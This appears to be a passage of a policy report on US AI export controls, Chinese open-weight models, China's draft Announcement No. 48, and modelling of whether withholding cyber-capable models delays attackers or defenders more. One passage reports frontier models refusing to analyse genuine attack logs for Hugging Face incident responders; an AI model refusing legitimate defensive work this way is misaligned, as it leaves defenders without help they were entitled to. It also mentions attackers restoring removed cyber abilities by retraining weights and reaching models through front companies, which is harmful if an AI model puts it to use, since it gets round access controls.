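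Open models are now good enough for much paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. They contrast these models with DeepSeek's R1, which alarmed investors in January 2025 but which, they say, nobody used for valuable work.

The open models are often cheaper too. For cyber tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, the British institute calculated a cost per task of $15.17 for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2 at the developers' advertised prices. But the American companies' smaller models are also cheap. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 53 percent cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini to 41 percent more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

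A frontier provider, however, also fixes faults, blocks some attacks and releases a better version within months. A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model has to arrange all this itself, but it keeps its documents on its own machines, and nobody can change the model or take it away. After June, a ministry might value this security and control more than a few points on a benchmark.

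The buyer's best alternative also depends on which other models the US government still allows. During the June ban, customers who lost Fable 5 could keep using Opus 4.8, another American model. For most of them it was the best substitute, since it was better than GLM-5.2 at rewriting software and building exploits.

An export delay should be shorter than the time by which open models trail American ones on the work customers actually do. If the United States sells its models abroad once they are six months old and open models trail by eight months, foreign customers can still buy something better than the free alternative. If open models trail by only four months, the American product is two months behind what anyone can download, and customers have little reason to pay for it.

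A downloadable model suits attackers better than it suits a bank, because attackers don't need a support contract. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

### China's Announcement No. 48

All this assumes that Chinese developers keep publishing their best models. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control catalogue. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that in recent years the catalogue has mostly listed technologies in which other countries depend on China, such as rare earth processing.

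Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model met any one of three tests:

- Training it took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten on some measure, such as overall performance, a specialised ability, safety or volume of use.

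The training test is the same as the one in the abandoned American AI Diffusion Rule, and no Chinese model had met it by 20 October. ChinaTalk puts the largest Chinese training runs at about a fifth of the test's threshold. The size test already covered four models, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, and it will soon cover more. In September Alibaba announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The ranking test is the vaguest, because the draft names no ranking body and a high place on a single narrow measure could be enough to meet it.

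The draft would also prohibit exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data" and require licences for many models trained on "important data". It would ban exports of certain AI tools that write malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.

The draft is much less strict on open models than these tests suggest. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Akin, explains that the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain, including published weights. New open-source releases could qualify for "automatic authorization". A ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* said this would let exporters proceed once they had registered the export.

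Beijing also treats hosted access differently from Washington. Foreigners could keep using a restricted Chinese model through an app or API without an export licence. Installing the same model on servers abroad would count as an export, although a Chinese company using its own foreign servers might get automatic approval. Washington's June order cut foreigners off from hosted models.

One part of the announcement took effect immediately, on 16 October. It requires exporters to register with the commerce ministry before they transfer any of the 40 technologies abroad, license them for use there or pass control of them to a foreign owner. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an alert from the Beijing law firm JT&N, gives licensing model weights as an example. It is less clear whether a developer must register before posting weights on a public website. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form has a field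 for exports made without a contract, which may be meant for such releases.

The comment period ended on 15 November without an immediate decision. Two days later JT&N still described the restrictions as proposals and warned companies not to treat the promised exemptions as law. Akin wrote on 20 November that the list of controlled technologies and the activities companies must register were still undecided.

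Developers had already begun to change what they released. Ding and Anderson reported on 17 November that Alibaba had launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their newest models. The draft may not be the only cause. Companies that sell hosted access have their own reasons to keep weights private, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August to test its security controls. ChinaTalk expects the opposite effect in the short run, because developers have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

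### If Beijing closes its models, or keeps publishing them

If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing their strongest models, American withholding would stay effective for longer. Models already downloaded would keep working but fall further behind each month, and foreign users would have to wait for an American or European developer to publish a better one. In the earlier numerical example, V, the value of withholding, would stay high for longer, so revocable terms would be worth more.

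The gain would be greater against attackers than against ordinary competition. Since the Chinese draft does not restrict hosted access, a company in Jakarta that lost its American model could still open an account with Alibaba, though it would then depend on a service that Beijing, rather than Washington, could stop. A criminal group would find a hosted Chinese model less useful than a download, because the provider could monitor its use and close the account.

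If Chinese developers keep releasing open-weight models, a broad American export ban would push foreign buyers toward them. Those buyers would get a model that may be good enough, often at a lower price, and the ban itself would be their strongest reason to choose it. The United States would give up sales for a lead that might last only a few months, and the loss would be greatest if AI progress is slow.

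The evidence from November suggests that rival open-weight models limit the option only partly. Moonshot cut back Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, yet the model led the open-weight field. If other developers do the same, American models with strong cyber abilities will keep their lead for longer, while ordinary office and coding models will face as much competition from free models as before. That would favour the kind of tiering Anthropic and OpenAI already use for cyber functions. This restraint may not hold, because anyone with the weights can train a model further and try to restore the abilities its developer removed.

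Beijing's choice also depends on how close its companies are to the frontier. Publishing suits a country that is behind, because it wins users and gives away little that others lack, but a country with the best model would have more to lose. The draft's ranking test fits this logic, since it would control a model once it ranked among the world's best. American officials can't assume that the lag will shrink steadily to nothing, because Beijing might close its models just as they caught up. But they can't count on Beijing doing so while the plan still includes automatic approval for open-source releases.

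Foreign users would have to prepare for export restrictions from both governments. Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Indian companies building on DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models now face uncertainty about future releases. But they can keep the versions they have already downloaded, which Fable's customers could not do in June.

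### Controls after publication, and American open models

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Nobody can recall the files, so a government would have to control something else that users need.

Chip controls restrict some users much more than others. The threshold in the November chip rule equals the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can slow the training of the next open model, but it would hardly affect a foreign bank that needs ten or twenty chips to run the current one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception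 for some American companies, so a company in Jakarta could find it harder to buy its own server.

Cloud companies might be another chokepoint. Z.ai sells its models through Amazon Web Services, and the US government could press Amazon to stop. That would inconvenience legitimate customers, who could move to a host in another country, and it wouldn't stop an attacker from running a private copy.

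American developers also publish weights, usually for models well below their own frontier. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b two days before it launched GPT-5. The open model scores about nine points lower on Epoch's index, a gap slightly larger than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. American developers now match Chinese ones among small models. Inkling 2 Mini, which the American company Thinking Machines released in late November, scores 20 points, the same as Qwen 3.8-27B. But no American open model matches Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a foreign buyer who wants the strongest downloadable model still has to choose a Chinese one.

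An American open model at the level of Kimi K3.1 Pro would give such buyers an alternative but little that they couldn't already get. Its developer would probably lose some hosted sales, and Washington could never withdraw the model. The risk to the American lead would depend on what the model was good at. If it only equalled Kimi K3.1 Pro on average but was much better at writing exploits, it would narrow the lead on the task that Washington most wants to control.

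## Who is delayed when a model is withheld

When the US government withholds a model from every foreigner, a Chinese intelligence service and a Japanese power company lose access to it on the same day, but the intelligence service may replace it sooner. It can try to steal the weights, open accounts through a front company or turn to a Chinese laboratory. The power company will probably wait until it can legally buy or download something as good. The ban mostly delays the wrong group if spies replace the model sooner than the people who defend networks against them.

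### Two random waits

Commey models this possibility mathematically. A developer withholds the weights of an AI model that can help both to attack and to protect computer networks. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, look for an adequate substitute, and so do defenders, the many software maintainers and organisations that protect systems. Each group finds one at a random time. Whether a substitute is adequate depends on the task, so a model that finds software flaws may replace the withheld one for that work but not for carrying out a whole intrusion.

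In Commey's baseline, adversaries find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at a rate of 0.70. Adversaries who are still waiting therefore have about a 1.8 percent chance of finding one in any given week, however long they have already waited. The average wait is one divided by the rate, or about 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, such as theft, distillation and a foreign release, its overall rate is the sum of the rates for each route.

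Commey proves that restriction gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes at a higher rate. The chance that a group has found a substitute by time t is 1 − e^(−rate × t), which is larger at every date for the group with the higher rate. Commey adds up these chances over all future dates, applying the same discount to later dates for both groups, so the group with the higher rate also has the larger total. If the rates are equal, the totals are too.

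This is a result about averages. With the baseline rates, defenders would still find a substitute first in about 42 cases out of 100.

The same formula shows how much each group would gain if the developer released the model immediately.

| After one year | Adversaries | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having a substitute if the model is withheld | 61% | 50% |
| Chance of having the capability if the model is released | 100% | 100% |
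| Gain from release, in percentage points | 39 | 50 |

After two years the gains shrink to about 15 and 25 points, because by then most members of both groups would have found a substitute anyway.

Commey assumed these rates for illustration, and other rates can reverse the result. If adversaries have a rate of 0.2 and defenders 1.5, release adds 82 points for adversaries and 22 for defenders. The realistic rate also depends on the adversary. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) accepts that restrictions hold back the typical attacker, who lacks the expertise to build effective tools around a weaker model. State-aligned groups and organised criminals, the main targets of policy, have that expertise.

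The model also assumes that the two groups find substitutes independently. That is reasonable for theft, but when Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, spies and hospitals could download them on the same day. Any difference in how long they wait then comes from hardware and staff. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, which an intelligence service can obtain more easily than a hospital.

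### Why release may still be worse

Even if sophisticated adversaries find substitutes faster, the developer may still have reason to withhold the model, because release would also help casual attackers. A teenager who wants to break into a school's computers has almost no other route to a frontier model, so release would give such an attacker nearly all of the model's ability. Safeguards that experts can remove may still deter many casual attackers.

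Publication is also permanent, which Commey counts as a separate cost of release, in addition to ordinary misuse.

The result also depends on how well each side uses the same ability. In the baseline, release adds 39 points for adversaries and 50 for defenders, who would wait longer if the model were withheld. If a given amount of ability lets adversaries do more than about 1.3 times as much harm as it lets defenders prevent, release does net harm even without counting casual misuse.

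Evidence on whether AI helps cyber attackers or defenders more is mixed. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested models in five nonpublic software environments, where the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The models scored higher at repairing flaws than at attacking them in two environments, and lower in three. Even after a repair stopped the first attack, another attack succeeded in 92 of 524 further tests.

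Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards did best in 44 percent and controlled access in 18 percent. But the share for controlled access ranged from 8 to 32 percent depending on how widely Commey varied the assumptions. These percentages reflect the chosen assumptions and don't measure how likely each policy is to be best in reality.

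### From releasing a model to exporting it

Commey's paper is about release policies, so a government would have to adjust the analysis in two ways before applying it to exports. First, the calculation should include only the delay to defenders abroad, country by country, because American defenders keep the model under an export ban. Second, a government that decides against a ban can allow hosted access abroad without letting the developer publish the weights. Commey's baseline assumes that controlled access leaves only 4 percent of the casual misuse that would follow from minimally restricted weights.

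Hosted access in Japan would give adversaries one more route to the capability, because they could pose as Japanese customers. Suppose this route adds 0.05 a year, an invented figure, to the adversaries' rate of 0.95. Their average wait would fall from 1.05 years to 1.00. Banning sales to Japan would therefore delay adversaries by about 19 days on average, and Japanese defenders by about 17 months. After one year, selling to Japan would have raised the adversaries' chance of having the capability by 2 percentage points and the defenders' chance by 50.

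If front companies were so easy to set up that the Japanese route added 1.0 a year instead, selling would raise the adversaries' chance by 24 points. That is still only half the defenders' gain, but it might justify a ban if attackers get much more out of the model than defenders do.

A ban on one country therefore delays adversaries substantially only if accounts there are one of their main routes to the model. If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, the ban doesn't reduce its abilities. Commey finds that restriction is then justified only if the casual misuse and permanent losses it avoids outweigh the defensive work it prevents. Hosted access would lead to less casual misuse and smaller permanent losses than publication does, which would further weaken the case for withholding.

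This calculation covers cyber attack and defence. A government that wants to keep Chinese developers from speeding up their AI research would need separate estimates, because a model that can adequately replace the withheld one for finding software flaws may be poor at assisting with research.

### When a head start for defenders is real

A developer can also give a model to selected defenders first and to everyone else later. Anthropic's Glasswing programme began this way, although Anthropic did not promise to release that model generally. Commey says that such a window gives defenders a real head start only if they finish deploying protection before the general release and before adversaries find a substitute for the model. Once they have the model, defenders still have to find the flaws, write and test repairs, and get users to install them.

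If defenders deploy protection at a rate of m a year, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of a, and the window lasts w years, the chance that defenders finish in time is:

m/(m + a) × (1 − e^(−(m + a)w))

Commey's baseline for m is 2.5, which means defenders take an average of about five months to get from access to protection. With a at 0.95, a one-year window succeeds about 70 percent of the time. A 30-day window, the longest early access the American preview scheme provides for, succeeds about 18 percent of the time. If defenders are slow (m = 0.5) and adversaries fast (a = 4), a one-year window succeeds 11 percent of the time, and a longer window cannot raise that above one in nine.

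*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) also favours a head start, for a different reason. Attackers have fewer steps to complete than defenders, who must test a repair and wait for users to install it. Giving both sides a better model speeds up both, but it makes attacks more frequent and hardly helps defenders. Defenders benefit when their model is better than the attackers'. For Mythos Preview, the paper calculates that the best head start is 168 days, which would make attacks about a fifth less frequent than under immediate public release.

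That estimate is fragile because it relies on success rates suggested by a panel of AI-generated experts and assumes that adversaries stay a full generation behind until the window ends. With Commey's baseline rate, adversaries would have about a 35 percent chance of finding a substitute within 168 days.

Companies' disclosures of software flaws provide better evidence. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 large American organisations in Glasswing with 267 Chinese firms, which could not join. The Glasswing group's disclosures more than doubled relative to those of the Chinese firms, and disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. The companies repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. Relative to 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40 percent, and that comparison ends in May because some of those firms may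 have gained access in June.

The share of the Glasswing group's flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds because the group disclosed more flaws. The number exploited did not change. This suggests that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but it is weaker evidence that anyone suffered fewer attacks. Mosk could not observe whether users installed the repairs, and Commey's condition depends on that.

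Some of the benefit of early access reached companies without it, because independent researchers shifted their attention to those companies' software. Researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing group's software reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software.

### Defending a network with a weaker model

Woodward and Rogoyski apply a similar concern to whole countries. They start from research on "trailing-edge" organisations, whose old systems and lack of money prevent them from adopting AI defences against stronger attackers. A friendly country can end up in the same position if another government's export ban denies frontier models to its defenders while its attackers use them. The attackers still have open-weight models, stolen accounts and jailbreaks.

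Woodward and Rogoyski present evidence that most intrusions exploit basic failings, which limits how much delayed access to a model matters today. Costa Rica declared a national emergency after a ransomware attack in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed. A ministry that leaves default passwords in place gains little from a model that finds subtle flaws in browsers. Woodward and Rogoyski accept this, call the danger "prospective rather than immediate" and advise poorer states to spend on basic security before training their own models.

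They also accept that much defensive work does not need a frontier model. An older one can sort through logs, review code and help decide which repairs to install first. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the website for sharing models. According to Commey, its staff first asked commercial frontier models to analyse the attack, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. It was more useful here than the stronger models, but one case can't show how often an older model is enough.

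Foreign defenders also benefit from American companies' work without having the model. If Microsoft uses a frontier model to find and repair a flaw in Windows, a bank in Osaka can install the repair. But the bank has to install it quickly, because attackers can study a repair to work out the flaw, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. Landolt and colleagues use a figure of about 63 days for the average time the software sector takes to deal with a known flaw. A country that installs repairs slowly may therefore become less safe as American companies publish more of them. Its main problem is slow installation, which access to the model would not solve by itself.

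Countries lose most from a ban if they run important software that nobody abroad will check, such as tax systems or power grid controls, and have skilled staff who could use the model to repair it. Many American allies do. Countries with few security staff lose less at first, because they could not have made much use of the model.

The argument will get stronger if frontier models keep improving at cyberattacks. Woodward and Rogoyski note that a full attempt in the British simulation of March 2026 cost only about £65. The models were still noisy and fairly easy to detect, so defenders had time to respond, but a country can't count on future models being as easy to detect.

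Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping access open for allied cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders even when a government cuts off everyone else. This would preserve much of the defensive benefit while giving adversaries few extra accounts to exploit.

### What a government would have to measure

Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured. Adapted to an export decision, they become questions for officials to answer about each country, for each capability they want to withhold:

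- How soon would adversaries find an adequate substitute, and how much sooner if they could use accounts in this country?
- How soon could the country's defenders find a substitute that they can afford and legally use?
- How long would those defenders take to turn access into installed protection, and which important systems would it cover?
- How many casual attackers would gain from hosted access despite the provider's filter?
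- How much harm would attackers do with the model, compared with the harm that the country's defenders would prevent with it?
- How often would the provider's safeguards refuse legitimate defensive work, and how quickly could a defender get an exception?

Officials could estimate some of these fairly cheaply. They could pay testers to open accounts through resellers in the country to see how long providers take to notice, and scan internet-connected computers to see how quickly organisations there install an important update. Providers already have records of refused requests, although someone would have to judge which ones were legitimate.

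The adversaries' wait is much harder to estimate, because a spy agency does not announce that it has stolen a model. Intelligence reports may help, as may test results for the strongest open-weight models, but the test results show only that a substitute exists, not whether a particular group is using it. Any estimate also goes out of date quickly, and Commey recommends reviewing a release decision whenever a new foreign model appears or the cost of running one falls sharply.

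It makes sense to estimate first how much adversaries depend on accounts in the country concerned. If testers find that blocking Japan would delay an adversary by only a few weeks, officials have little reason to withhold the model from Japanese defenders, even if the other estimates remain rough. If testers find that most of an adversary's access runs through resellers in one country, officials could first require stricter identity checks there and withhold the model only if those checks fail.
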